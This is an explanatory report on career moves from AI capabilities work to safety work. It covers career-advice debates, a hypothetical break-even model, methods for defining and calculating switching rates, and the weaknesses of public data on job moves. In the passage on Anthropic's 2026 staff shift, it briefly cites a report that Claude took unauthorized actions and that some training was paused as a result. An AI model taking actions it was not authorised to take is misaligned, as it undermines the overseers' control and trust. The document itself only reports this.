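# Evidence on researchers moving from AI capabilities teams to safety work

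## The career-capital argument and why it depends on how many people switch

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of their researchers and engineers do capabilities work, which aims mainly to improve the models' abilities through pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), scaling models up, or reinforcement learning for performance. A smaller group does safety work, which aims mainly to reduce harm from advanced AI and includes alignment research (getting AI systems to do what people intend), tests for dangerous abilities, governance and advocacy. Much safety work happens outside the labs, in government institutes, universities and nonprofits.

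Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe nevertheless apply for capabilities jobs. They plan to spend a few years at a frontier lab and then switch from a job that is mainly capabilities work to one that is mainly safety work. They hope to take career capital with them, meaning the skills, reputation, contacts and savings from one job that make later work more effective. Whether this is a good plan depends partly on values, partly on forecasts about AI, and partly on how many of the people who start out with this plan ever switch. There appears to be no reliable published figure for how many do.

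### The case for going to a lab first

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) is the main treatment of the question. It is a career review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want their work to do good. The staff revised it heavily in August 2024, and the two versions differ in tone. In June 2023, 80,000 Hours told early-career readers that career capital was probably the biggest effect of a job at a leading lab and generally mattered more than the direct impact of the work. On this view, a junior employee probably has little impact, good or bad, but can learn technical skills that are hard to get elsewhere, meet the people who build the systems, and leave with an impressive credential.

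In 2023, 80,000 Hours had a fairly short list of lab jobs to avoid unless the reader felt "awesome" about the lab as a force for good. The list covered work that makes very large training runs more efficient, marketing, commercialisation and fundraising. By 2024, 80,000 Hours had widened it to nearly every job not aimed at reducing risk, from research on scaling to sales and HR, though it still ranked the labs among the best places to gain career capital for AI safety. It also changed the heading "Be ready to switch" to "Be ready to quit". A footnote in the newer version discusses the career-capital plan of taking a somewhat harmful job now to do more good later. The staff write that they are "wary" of this plan because people can use the same reasoning to excuse unethical conduct. They suggest building career capital elsewhere if possible, but don't say the plan is always wrong.

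Both versions draw on a small survey, 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*. The staff asked the 22 people they thought best informed, whom they also knew to hold a range of views, whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance capabilities. Eleven replied, and the staff published their answers in full, lightly edited and without names. The article is a good collection of arguments, but it is a poor measure of expert opinion because the staff picked people partly for their disagreements, half of those asked didn't answer, and readers can't tell which of the experts are paid by a lab.

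Expert 1 makes the strongest case for the career-capital plan, despite wishing that the labs would slow down. Expert 1 thinks an early-career person who can get a technical job at a lab should probably take it if they would find it more interesting and a better fit than the alternatives. In Expert 1's view, this holds across a wide range of beliefs about how bad capabilities progress is, because the skills gained probably do more good than a junior person's capabilities work does harm. The argument applies less to raising money for a lab or hyping its results, which teach little that transfers to safety work. The advice would probably also differ for someone highly confident that advancing capabilities is extremely bad. Applicants should ask about the lab's safety teams before settling for a pure capabilities job, since a reasonable fraction of the time they can tilt the role towards safety.

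Expert 8 tries to estimate the harm. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds 1/6,000 to the effort. Expert 8 weighs that tiny increase against the benefits of a risk-aware person learning a neighbouring field and perhaps rising to a position where they can shape how a lab behaves. Expert 10 agrees that the marginal engineer or researcher usually does little harm, and thinks that career capital and influence can easily outweigh it.

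### Objections, and the replies to them

Expert 1 also gives one of the main reasons to doubt the plan. In Expert 1's experience, people at the labs tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, which the expert attributes largely to motivated reasoning and social conformity. Inertia is another problem. A capabilities job is comfortable and the promotions keep coming, so the employee ends up "never quite getting around to working on the most core safety stuff". Expert 1 would be most excited by an alignment researcher who spends time both inside and outside the labs.

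The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes the point much more forcefully in 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, a 2024 podcast interview. The host, Rob Wiblin, describes the plan as working on capabilities for a while, then moving to a safety role with the credibility gained at a leading lab. Wiblin reasons that because far more people work on capabilities than on safety, one extra person adds proportionally less to capabilities than to safety, so the trade looks decent for someone who is really committed to switching later.

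Mowshowitz gives several reasons for refusing the trade. After several years of capabilities work, a person should not be confident of still caring about alignment in the same way, because people absorb a company's culture more than they expect to. This gradual change in aims or beliefs is called value drift. They also should not be confident that a safety team will have room for them or let them do anything meaningful. Each additional safety researcher will contribute less as the field grows, so one more in five years' time will add less than one more today. Finally, he thinks people should never do serious harm now in the hope of doing good later, and he compares the plan to working for the tobacco company Philip Morris with the same hope.

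His doubt about the opening soon looked well founded. The safety team he and Wiblin had in mind was OpenAI's Superalignment team. According to 80,000 Hours, several of its senior members resigned in spring 2024, complaining of a lack of support, and OpenAI dissolved the team. A capabilities researcher who had been counting on transferring to that team would have had to find another route.

Mowshowitz also disputes the arithmetic behind Expert 8's 1/6,000. He counts only the people who push the frontier forward, and puts them at hundreds or perhaps low thousands. At one point he uses 2,000, which makes the share three times as large. That share is still small, so the dispute depends more on how much the whole group's work matters than on the size of the group. He adds that the labs hire everyone they can find above a certain standard, so a new recruit displaces nobody. Staff at 80,000 Hours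 also reject the common defence that somebody else would do the job anyway. They argue that high salaries and fast hiring point to a shortage of talent, and that an offer is some evidence that the person will do the work better than the next candidate.

Several of the anonymous experts in 80,000 Hours' collection object to the harm done by capabilities work and barely discuss a later switch to safety. Expert 3 holds that capabilities work brings disaster closer, and that this completely outweighs any benefit from knowing the field or influencing colleagues. Expert 5 advises working at a company that doesn't advance the frontier of capabilities and keeps its research closed. Expert 9 thinks a very talented person has double the impact by choosing safety, since this both slows capabilities work and speeds up safety work. Expert 6, who is otherwise moderate, would still avoid work on the main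 bottlenecks to general AI unless it has a clear benefit for alignment or comes with careful safeguards, "even if there is a learning or career upside".

Defenders have answers to most of these objections. Holden Karnofsky responds to the concern about harm in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, arguing that little would change if safety-minded people withdrew, because many of those building AI don't want to slow down. (Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president.) Wiblin responded to the moral concern on 80,000 Hours, saying he had heard of animal advocates who took ordinary jobs in factory farming, learned how the industry thinks, and later used the knowledge at an advocacy organisation. He wasn't sure whether this was brilliant or crazy but couldn't dismiss it out of hand, while Mowshowitz said he couldn't imagine doing it.

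Most of the replies on drift suggest precautions. Expert 4 favours taking a capabilities job to build skills if the person keeps friends who worry about AI risk and keeps reading new work on it, and opposes it otherwise. Expert 10 tells readers to avoid any financial or psychological position that would make switching too hard. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes similar precautions in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He published his main views on AI risk before he joined, plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with his colleagues, and intends to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave. He declines to promise that his views won't move towards those of his colleagues, since they might be right. His case is more relevant to drift than to switching, because he took a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, which he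 regards as a contribution to safety from the first day.

Several financial obstacles work against these precautions. 80,000 Hours notes that the labs pay enough to make leaving hard for some people, and that the pay often rewards staying for the first few years, an arrangement known as golden handcuffs. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Governments and independent evaluators, among the obvious employers for people making the switch, may hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in the lab.

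### A break-even condition

The disagreement is easier to follow in symbols. Suppose that a person does m years of capabilities work, and that each year does harm h. With probability p she then switches and does n years of safety work. A year of safety work is worth v without lab experience, and the experience raises that value by a fraction g. Her alternative is to look for safety work straight away. With probability q she gets it, and then does it for all n + m years. Going to the lab first comes out ahead when

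p·n·(1+g)·v − m·h > q·(n+m)·v

This inequality is an illustration rather than a finding from the literature, and the numbers below are hypothetical. The example assumes three years at the lab, then ten years of safety work with a 50% gain from experience. It sets v to 1 and h to 0.2, so five years of capabilities work undo one ordinary year of safety work. The left side is then 15p − 0.6 and the right side is 13q. For someone with an even chance of getting safety work directly (q = 0.5), p has to exceed 7.1/15, or about 47%. For someone with a one in ten chance (q = 0.1), p has to exceed 1.9/15, or about 13%.

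So the plan suits people who can't yet get into safety work. But frontier labs hire very selectively, so someone with an offer from one is probably a strong candidate elsewhere too, which puts q closer to the first figure than to the second. They may also already have most of the skills the job was supposed to teach, which makes g smaller.

The condition includes only m years of harm, which assumes that everyone who fails to switch leaves capabilities work after year three. Many of them would presumably stay. If they stay for the other n years, the left side falls by a further (1−p)·n·h. The table shows how this and a few other changes to the example affect the threshold.

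| Change to the example | p must exceed, if q = 0.5 | p must exceed, if q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 13% |
| Lab experience adds nothing (g = 0) | 71% | 19% |
| Only three years remain for safety work (n = 3) | 80% | 27% |
| A capabilities year does as much harm as a safety year does good (h = 1) | 63% | 29% |
| People who don't switch stay ten more years (h = 0.2) | 54% | 23% |
| People who don't switch stay ten more years (h = 1) | 78% | 57% |

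The row for n = 3 matters to anyone who expects very powerful AI soon, because three years of preparation would then use up half the available time. Mowshowitz's point about the falling value of an extra safety researcher has a similar effect, because v would be lower after the switch than before it.

Mowshowitz and 80,000 Hours both recommend a third option that the inequality leaves out, which is to get the experience at an AI company that isn't advancing the frontier. Suppose such a job does no harm and raises the value of later safety work by 30% instead of 50%. With ten years of safety work to follow, the job is worth 13p, compared with 15p − 0.6 for the lab job. If the chance of switching is the same from both places, the lab job is worth more only when that chance is above 30%. If financial incentives to stay make it harder to switch from a lab, the required chance is higher.

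Some people in this debate would hold the same view whatever the value of p. Once h reaches 5, three years of capabilities work cancel out everything that ten years of improved safety work can add, so the plan has no net benefit even if the switch is certain. Experts 3 and 5 seem to think the harm is about that large or larger. Expert 8, at the other extreme, sees benefits in having risk-aware people in capabilities roles even if they never leave, so a low p would do little to weaken that case. The switching rate is a crux for people in between, who think that capabilities work does some harm, that a few years of it is justified by a better safety career, and that the safety career will follow. Expert 1 and Wiblin reason roughly this way, and so, probably, do many of the people who take the jobs.

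### What the advice offers in place of a number

Nearly everyone quoted above has an opinion about p, but none of them estimates it. Wiblin considers the trade reasonable "if you actually are committed to doing that". Mowshowitz thinks that people will not "very often" leave after three years as the same person who walked in, but he gives no count of those who did or didn't. Expert 4 "would not be surprised to hear a story" of someone who joined a lab to build skills and came to regard AI risk as overblown, but doesn't report an actual case. 80,000 Hours writes that some people stay longer than they think they should, presumably because its staff have seen or heard of cases, but "some" could mean 5% of the people who planned to leave or 80%.

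These opinions have some value, since several come from people who appear to know the labs well and the mechanisms they describe are believable. But the plausible values of p fall on both sides of the thresholds in the table. If 60% of those who intend to switch do so, the plan passes in all six rows for someone with a one-in-ten chance of getting safety work directly, but in only two rows for someone with an even chance. If 10% switch, it fails in every row for both.

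The precautions are equally untested. Expert 4 recommends the job only if the person keeps up friendships and reading outside the lab, which implies that these habits raise p by a large amount. That may well be true, but checking it would mean comparing people who kept the habits with people who let them lapse, and nothing in the advice literature suggests that anybody has tried. 80,000 Hours' Expert 10 advises people to constantly ask themselves whether they could still make the switch, but they can rely only on their own judgement, which Expert 1 expects the job to affect.

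A switching rate drawn from the careers of real capabilities staff would be a starting point for estimating p, the chance that someone who joins intending to switch actually does. It would not measure p directly, because a lab's staff includes many people who never intended to switch. Calculating even this cruder rate requires deciding which moves to count.

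## What counts as a switch and how a rate is calculated

A switching rate is the number of people who switched within a stated time, divided by the number who could have. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues calculated a similar rate for AI researchers who moved from universities into industry. They traced people through the affiliations on their papers and found that 4,751 of 60,701, or 8%, had moved.

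To get that number, the team assigned each researcher each year to the institution named on most of her papers, which kept internships and short visits out of the count. A researcher counted as a switcher if she started in academia and then spent at least one year mainly in industry, even if she later went back. The team left out anyone they could observe for less than five years and anyone who had dropped out of the data before 2015. Their total includes 1,837 people who had only ever worked in industry and so could not switch. Leaving them out raises the rate only from 7.8% to 8.1%, but the equivalent choice at a frontier lab, such as whether to include product engineers, could change the rate a great deal.

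Jurowetzki and colleagues used a long list of search terms to distinguish companies from universities and government agencies, but no such list will separate capabilities work from safety work.

### Whose job was capabilities work

The definitions given earlier classify work by its main aim, so a pretraining engineer who joins a nonprofit to test models for dangerous abilities has clearly switched. But several experts in 80,000 Hours' anonymous survey think the line between safety and capabilities work is blurry, and their examples cover many jobs. Expert 2 points to amplification, a family of methods in which people supervise an AI system with help from other AI systems. It is closely tied to capabilities, but Expert 2 thinks a complete solution to the safety problem needs it. Expert 6 observes that aligning a language model makes it more useful, so the same work can be called either safety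 or capabilities. Expert 8 adds robustness and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and thinks the distinction is often too fuzzy to guide decisions.

Expert 8 also notes that the boundary of the safety field has moved. Interpretability was once on the edge of the field, and many people now regard it as a good long-term bet. A researcher who worked on it throughout could be counted as a switcher if someone classified her old job by the old standard and her current job by the new one.

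Expert 9 is more hopeful about telling safety work from capabilities work. This expert thinks much of the best alignment work also advances capabilities, but that capabilities work rarely helps alignment, and then only by accident. If so, few pretraining or scaling jobs would need reclassifying, and most doubtful cases would be jobs already labeled safety. Expert 9 also recommends classifying jobs by team and type of work instead of by employer, since a lab known for talking about safety can have large teams speeding up capabilities.

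The AI researcher Richard Ngo goes further in *Defining alignment research*, an online essay, and calls the distinction confused. He thinks "alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems fairly well but research badly. In his view, sorting research by its effects fails because important results tend to have uses nobody predicted, and because alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. He also argues that most machine-learning research belongs in neither class, because it improves performance on a narrow task and is unlikely to generalise far. He calls this applications research and says it makes the published ratios of capabilities researchers to alignment researchers very misleading. Counting applications researchers as capabilities staff would distort a switching rate in the same way. For example, adding 1,000 product engineers to a group of 1,000 capabilities staff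 halves the rate if none of the engineers switch.

A commenter on the essay proposes sorting research by the researcher's goal, which is close to the definition used here. Ngo replies with two awkward cases: many interpretability researchers simply want to know how neural networks work, and someone on a scaling team may want to train a frontier model so that others can study its alignment. The commenter's rule would count the second person's work as alignment research, and Ngo would bet that part of Anthropic's scaling team thinks this way. The commenter answers that people usually say what their motives are, and can judge them more easily than the long-term effects of their work. That is a fair defence of the rule for a survey, where a researcher can ask about motives, but it is less help to someone working from job titles, who has to guess the aim from the team's name.

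Four kinds of job are undecidable from a title alone:

- **Post-training**, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Post-training Personality*, a job advertisement, describes a team whose training methods shape both what agents can do and what they are like to work with. Its subjects run from coding and long tasks to factuality and calibrated reasoning.
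- **Evaluations.** A test for dangerous abilities is safety work, but a lab can also use tests to make a model more able. The same advertisement asks the new researcher to turn insights into evaluations, training data and reward signals.
- **Interpretability**, for the reasons Expert 8 and Ngo give.
- **Security.** Protecting a model from thieves reduces the risk of misuse and also protects the company's property. 80,000 Hours takes a side on this one: its job board lists "AI safety, policy & security roles only" for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

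Tracking team names instead has a different problem, because labs reorganise. OpenAI's Model Behavior team worked on reducing sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whatever users believe. In 2025 the company merged it into Post Training, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025). Anyone who had counted the old team as safety and the new one as capabilities would have recorded its members as switching to capabilities, though their work may not have changed. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety in July 2026. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that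 assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), though nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams now handle areas such as biological and cyber risk.

Switches can still be counted when the line between capabilities and safety work is unclear, as long as most jobs fall clearly on one side. The practical approach is to classify people by their duties, apply the same standard to the old job and the new one, and calculate the rate twice, once with the doubtful moves and once without them. If the two results are far apart, the unclear line is a serious problem for that group.

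### Which destinations count, and for how long

The definition used here counts a transfer within a lab as a switch, which fits the career-capital plan. But someone asking whether labs supply talent to governments and independent evaluators would want to exclude these transfers. Moves to another lab's safety team raise the same issue. They also raise the question of whether joining Anthropic in any role counts as a switch, which matters for the GPT-3 paper's author list, discussed later.

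The 80,000 Hours job board gives a reasonable picture of where a switcher might go outside the labs. It lists research nonprofits such as Redwood Research and FAR AI, the UK's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office, and policy groups such as GovAI and RAND. Other entries are harder to classify. Epoch AI studies and forecasts the development of AI, the Tarbell Center supports journalism about it, and AE Studio combines alignment research with building production AI systems. A former capabilities researcher could do safety work or other work at any of these organizations, so the new job should be classified by its main aim, as the old one was.

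The new job also has to last for a move to count as a switch. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers into security, reliability and privacy. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes the move as part of a shift of resources toward model security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes it as temporary. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had met them by early summer. Very few of these moves probably count as switches, because product engineers may not have been doing capabilities work before, reliability isn't obviously safety work, and a few months is a short time.

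The same post mentions a more relevant group, researchers who rotated from pretraining or reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Their old jobs were clearly capabilities work, and at least some of their new ones were safety work. Anthropic doesn't say how many there were. A rule with no minimum duration would count them all, while a one-year minimum would exclude anyone who went back by the summer.

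One year seems a sensible minimum, and Jurowetzki and colleagues used it. It should apply to total time in safety work, not time in one post. According to TNW, Dylan Scandinaro ran OpenAI's Preparedness team for about five months before moving to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. If the count restarted with each new title, a reorganisation could exclude someone who had stayed in safety work throughout. A minimum also requires longer follow-up, because a five-year study would end too soon to show whether someone who entered safety work in month 55 stayed for a year.

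A switching rate can count everybody who ever switched or only those still in safety work at the end. The choice determines how to treat people who go back, such as John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder whose moves come up later. The second count fits the break-even condition better, because that condition assumes ten years of safety work, and somebody who returns to capabilities after one year has done only a tenth of that. Publishing the years of safety work that the whole group went on to do would be better still, but it takes more data.

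### One invented cohort and five rates

A cohort is a group fixed at a starting date and followed forward, whatever its members do next. As an invented example to show the arithmetic, suppose a lab has 1,000 capabilities staff on the starting date and somebody traces all of them for five years. Forty transfer to safety work inside the lab, 15 join another lab's safety team, 10 join a nonprofit or government institute, and 5 take up governance or advocacy. That makes 70 switchers, of whom 10 later return to capabilities work. In all, 400 people leave the lab, including the 30 who switched by leaving.

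| Rule | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All switches | 70 / 1,000 | 7% |
| Without internal transfers | 30 / 1,000 | 3% |
| Only moves to employers outside the labs | 15 / 1,000 | 1.5% |
| Switchers as a share of people who left the lab | 30 / 400 | 7.5% |
| All switches, minus people who returned | 60 / 1,000 | 6% |

All five rates are correct, even though the largest is five times the smallest. The 7% and 7.5% are close only by coincidence, since the first includes 40 people who never left and the second excludes everyone who stayed. The share of leavers is tempting to calculate because departures are easier to see from outside than internal moves. But it measures something different, because it also depends on how many people leave for other reasons. If 200 of those people had stayed, the share would double to 15% without one more person going into safety.

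If 20 of the 40 internal transfers went into security or post-training, which are border cases, the first figure becomes a range from 5% to 7%.

None of these is the p in the break-even condition. Suppose that 140 of the 1,000 arrived intending to switch and that all 70 switchers came from among them. Then p would be 50%, just above the 47% threshold in the earlier example. If half of the 70 had never planned to switch, p would be 25%, well below the threshold, but the table would be the same.

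### Why the time people spend in the job matters

After five years, most of the invented cohort have not switched. Some of them will switch later, but the data don't include those moves, a gap statisticians call censoring. So 7% is the share who switched within five years, and the share who ever switch must be higher.

If everyone in a cohort starts on the same date, censoring can be handled by stating the period the rate covers. Censoring distorts the rate more when people start at different times, as they do at any growing lab. Suppose a second hypothetical lab doubles its hiring each year, taking on 100 capabilities staff at the start of year one and 1,600 at the start of year five, and its staff behave exactly like the first cohort.

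| Start of year | People hired | Years observed by end of year five | Person-years | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 500 | 7 |
| 2 | 200 | 4 | 800 | 11 |
| 3 | 400 | 3 | 1,200 | 17 |
| 4 | 800 | 2 | 1,600 | 23 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 1 | 1,600 | 23 |
| Total | 3,100 | | 5,700 | 81 |

Dividing switches by people gives 81/3,100, or 2.6%, at the second lab, against 7% in the first cohort. The difference comes entirely from hiring dates, because more than half of the second lab's staff have been there for only one year. It isn't evidence that they are less willing to switch.

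Person-years fix this. A person-year is one person observed for one year while still able to switch. In the first cohort, the 930 people who never switched contribute five each, or 4,650. (This treats those who left for other work as still able to switch, which is generous.) The 70 switchers contribute two and a half each on average if their moves are spread evenly, which adds 175. The rate is then

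switches / person-years = 70 / 4,825 = about 1.45 per 100 person-years

At the second lab, removing the time after each switch reduces the total from 5,700 to about 5,600 person-years. Dividing 81 by 5,600 again gives 1.45 per 100 person-years. If the yearly rate r stays constant, the chance of switching within t years is 1 − e^(−rt). For r = 0.0145 and t = 5, this is again 7%.

The main weakness of this calculation is that it assumes r stays constant. Financial incentives to stay could keep people from switching for a few years and then expire. Suppose that nobody switches in the first two years, and that the first cohort's 70 switches are spread evenly over years three to five. The second lab would then have only about 25 switches in nearly 5,700 person-years. That is 0.44 per 100 person-years, or about 2% over five years, although the true figure is still 7%. The estimate is too low because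 most of the person-years come from people too new to switch.

Survival analysis deals with this by taking each year of service separately. (The name comes from medicine, where the event is usually a death.) For each year, the analyst counts the people who reached it without switching and calculates the share who switched during it. At the second lab, 700 people reach a third year and 16 of them switch; 293 reach a fourth year and 7 switch; 95 reach a fifth year and 2 switch. Multiplying the shares who did not switch gives 0.977 × 0.976 × 0.979, or about 0.93, so about 7% switch within five years. Recent hires count only for the years they have served. However, the fifth-year figure depends on 95 early employees and two switches, so one more switch would raise it by half.

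When people leave the lab for other work and the analyst loses track of them, the standard method treats them as switching to safety work at the same rate as those who stayed. There is no particular reason to believe they do, which is a good argument for tracing people after they leave.

Jurowetzki and colleagues used a method from this family, the Cox model, which estimates how a person's characteristics raise or lower the rate of an event at any given time. With only basic controls, their estimates imply that researchers who publish on deep learning move into industry at about 1.8 times the rate of those who don't. This falls to about 1.2 times once they add citations, output and professional networks. The same approach could show whether pretraining staff switch less often than post-training staff, or whether people switch more once their shares vest. However, copying their requirement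 of five observable years would be a mistake, because it would discard 3,000 of the 3,100 people at the second lab.

### What to publish with a rate

A reader can interpret a switching rate only if it comes with at least the following:

- the starting group, meaning which labs, which dates and which jobs, including what happened to post-training, interpretability, evaluations, security and product staff
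- the destinations that count, with internal transfers shown separately
- the minimum time in the new job, and the treatment of people who go back
- the number of switchers and the number of people in the group, as well as how many nobody could trace
- the length of follow-up, plus person-years or a survival estimate if people started at different times

Untraced people are easy to forget, but they can change the rate. If 200 of the 1,000 people in the first cohort could not be traced and 70 of the other 800 had switched, the rate would be 7% of the whole cohort or 8.75% of those traced. If all 200 untraced people had also switched, the rate would be 27%.

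For the invented cohort, an adequate statement might read: "Of 1,000 people doing mainly capabilities work at one lab on the starting date, 70 (7%) moved to mainly safety work within five years, 40 of them within the same lab. Ten of the 70 later returned to capabilities work. We set no minimum time in the new job and traced all 1,000 people."

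## What public career records and trackers of job moves show

Nobody appears to have published the rate at which capabilities researchers at a real lab switch to safety work. There is plenty of data on AI careers from venture capitalists, data vendors, economists, hobbyists and automatic search tools. But nearly all of it omits the kind of work people did before and after a move, which is needed to identify a switch. Much of it also leaves out the people who stayed, who must be counted to calculate a rate.

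### An estimate with no data behind it

One source does give an annual number. According to Longterm Wiki's *Capabilities-to-Safety Pipeline Model*, a page on an online reference site about AI risk, 50 to 400 researchers a year move from capabilities work to safety work. The central estimate is a product of five numbers:

75,000 × 0.25 × 0.125 × 0.25 × 0.325 ≈ 190

The model starts with 75,000 experienced machine-learning researchers worldwide. It assumes that a quarter are aware of safety concerns, one in eight of those considers a move, a quarter of those actively explore it, and about a third of those make the move.

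None of the five numbers seems to be a measurement. Longterm Wiki's data page for the model has an empty source list and shows zero footnotes and external links. Some tables list surveys of OpenAI researchers or hiring data from Redwood Research as sources, but don't identify a particular survey, its date or how many people answered. The to-do list still includes finishing the section on limitations.

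The arithmetic also has problems. Using the lowest value at every stage gives 50 researchers a year, as the page states, but using the highest gives 540. The page gives 400 because its flowchart caps the number of people exploring a move at 1,000, although its percentages allow 1,350. A table further down puts current transitions at 200 to 400 a year, a range that excludes the central estimate.

Even with better inputs, this calculation wouldn't give a switching rate for frontier labs, because they employ only 5,000 to 10,000 of the 50,000 to 100,000 researchers in the pool. The rest work at universities, other technology companies and startups, and many of them presumably do narrow applied research that Ngo would call neither capabilities nor alignment.

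The page also claims that 20 to 35 people a year transfer from capabilities to safety work inside Anthropic. That figure can't be traced, because the page names no document and Anthropic gave no count when it described rotating researchers into safeguards and security. The range of 50 to 400 is not usable even as a rough guide, because it is a chain of guesses about a different population.

### Lists compiled from news reports

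News reports describe real people's job moves, and automatic tools can compile them into lists. Keenable runs one such tool, which searches the web to answer a user's question and writes a report. The company states in an attached notice that it does not review or verify the contents and that the AI may have made errors in extracting them.

Between 24 and 28 August 2026, the tool gave at least four different answers to roughly the same question about which researchers had moved between frontier labs since January 2025. Keenable lists 21 moves in *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* (2026), 27 in *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* (2026), 33 in *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026), and 51 in *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* (2026).

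Differences in scope explain some of the gap between the scans' counts. The 51-move scan covers any organisation developing frontier general-purpose models and includes research leaders and technical founders, while the 33-move scan covers only five labs. But the 27-move scan covers nine labs, including Mistral, Cohere and Safe Superintelligence, and lists fewer moves than the five-lab scan.

The 21-move scan allows a more direct check because its full table of names is public. Only one of its moves, from xAI to Anthropic, involves a lab outside the five. Counting only those five labs would leave 20 moves, compared with 33 in the scan that used the five-lab list. The choice of labs therefore explains none of the difference between these two scans, since adjusting for it widens the gap from 12 moves to 13.

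Moves from OpenAI to Meta provide another test of the scans, because every scan should include researchers who took this route, whatever other labs it covers. The table adds a fifth scan, Keenable's *Meta raided OpenAI in mid-2025, then Anthropic drained Google DeepMind* (2026).

| Scan | Labs covered | Moves from OpenAI to Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Keenable, 51 moves | Any developer of frontier general-purpose models | 13 |
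| Keenable, 43 moves | Seven | 12 |
| Keenable, 27 moves | Nine | 12 |
| Keenable, 21 moves | No fixed list; six appear in the table | 7 |

Another scan, Keenable's *OpenAI-to-Meta accounts for more than a third of identified frontier-lab moves* (2026), lists 14 people on this route. So for the same route and nearly the same period, the tool can return twice as many names in one scan as in another. The shortest of these lists omits Shengjia Zhao, who left OpenAI for Meta and soon became chief scientist of its superintelligence group. A search that can miss someone that prominent will surely miss an ordinary pretraining engineer. The same report says it represents eight labs, but only six appear in its table.

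The scans also differ on which lab is losing people. In the 51-move scan, more people left OpenAI than any other lab. In Keenable's *Google DeepMind is the biggest donor in the frontier talent shuffle* (2026), 18 of 36 came from DeepMind. The most common route in Keenable's *Frontier AI talent movement* (2026) was from Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI, with six of 25 moves. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way* (2026) lists only 14 moves, at least ten of them out of Thinking Machines Lab and DeepMind, so at most four could be from OpenAI to Meta.

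Even if these lists were perfect, they would be nearly useless for counting switches from capabilities to safety work, because they track moves between labs. They omit people who left OpenAI for Redwood Research or the UK's AI Security Institute, for example. The 51-move scan excludes departures with no known frontier-lab destination, as well as internal reorganisations, which rules out transfers to a lab's own safety team. The only switch that could appear is from a capabilities job at one lab to a safety job at another.

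Even that kind of switch is hard to recognise. The 21-move table has no column for a person's job. It records that Dylan Scandinaro went from Anthropic to OpenAI, but not that he went to run the Preparedness team or what he had been doing at Anthropic. The 27-move and 33-move scans include a column on roles or research context, so a reader could use them to find possible switches and check each one by hand.

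*Exodus*, a tracker described on the forum Hacker News in March 2026, covers a wider range of destinations. Its developer, fabioperez (2026), reports more than 240 moves across more than 80 companies, including moves to startups that former lab staff founded. An AI system helps collect the entries, and the developer checks them against published sources. Users can filter by role, seniority, company and period, but the developer's description mentions no category for safety work.

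Searching *Exodus* for moves to safety organisations would probably turn up real examples, but it would not give a rate, because the tracker leaves out people who stayed. Press coverage also favours famous leavers and people who start companies. fabioperez reports that Google and DeepMind together lost 58 people and got 13 back, but broader data on DeepMind suggest the opposite of the steep decline those figures imply.

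### Workforce data cover more people, but not their work

Zeki Data, a British company, tracks technical staff through public information. In August 2026 it followed 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). DeepMind was still hiring about two such people for every one who left.

The group Zeki tracks is much closer to a list of capabilities staff than any group drawn from news reports. It includes research scientists, research engineers and machine-learning engineers, and excludes managers, interns and customer-facing staff. It also includes "members of technical staff", and it is impossible to tell from that title whether someone works on pretraining or alignment. The company acknowledges that it may undercount because it relies on public information.

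Nolan reports that, of the people who left DeepMind during the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The remaining 40% includes anyone who went to safety nonprofits, government institutes, startups, universities or other technology companies, but the article doesn't break it down.

The share of leavers who joined Anthropic shows why data on destinations needs to include job descriptions. If joining Anthropic in any role counts as a switch to safety work, at least a quarter of DeepMind's technical leavers switched. Under the definition used here, those who took capabilities jobs at Anthropic did not switch, so the true share of this group who switched could be anywhere from none to all.

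Zeki classifies people by expertise. Specialists in language models and multimodal systems (which handle images or sound as well as text) made up 19.2% of DeepMind's leavers and 15.6% of its joiners. Zeki also has categories for robotics, computer vision and machine learning for science. Its published figures don't include a category for alignment or safety evaluations, though it could presumably add one.

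Another of Zeki's measures, the ratio of arrivals to departures, depends on a lab's growth as well as its staff's loyalty. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 to 1 in spring 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. Suppose two labs each start a year with 100 staff and lose 10 of them. If one grows by 10%, it has to hire 20 people, so its ratio is 2 to 1. If the other doubles in size, it has to hire 110, so its ratio is 11 to 1. Anthropic's technical headcount has grown by about 152% a year since 2022 and DeepMind's by 27%, so much of the difference between their ratios must come from growth.

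The *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) from the venture capital firm SignalFire found that 80% of new employees at Anthropic were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The data come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not keep up to date.

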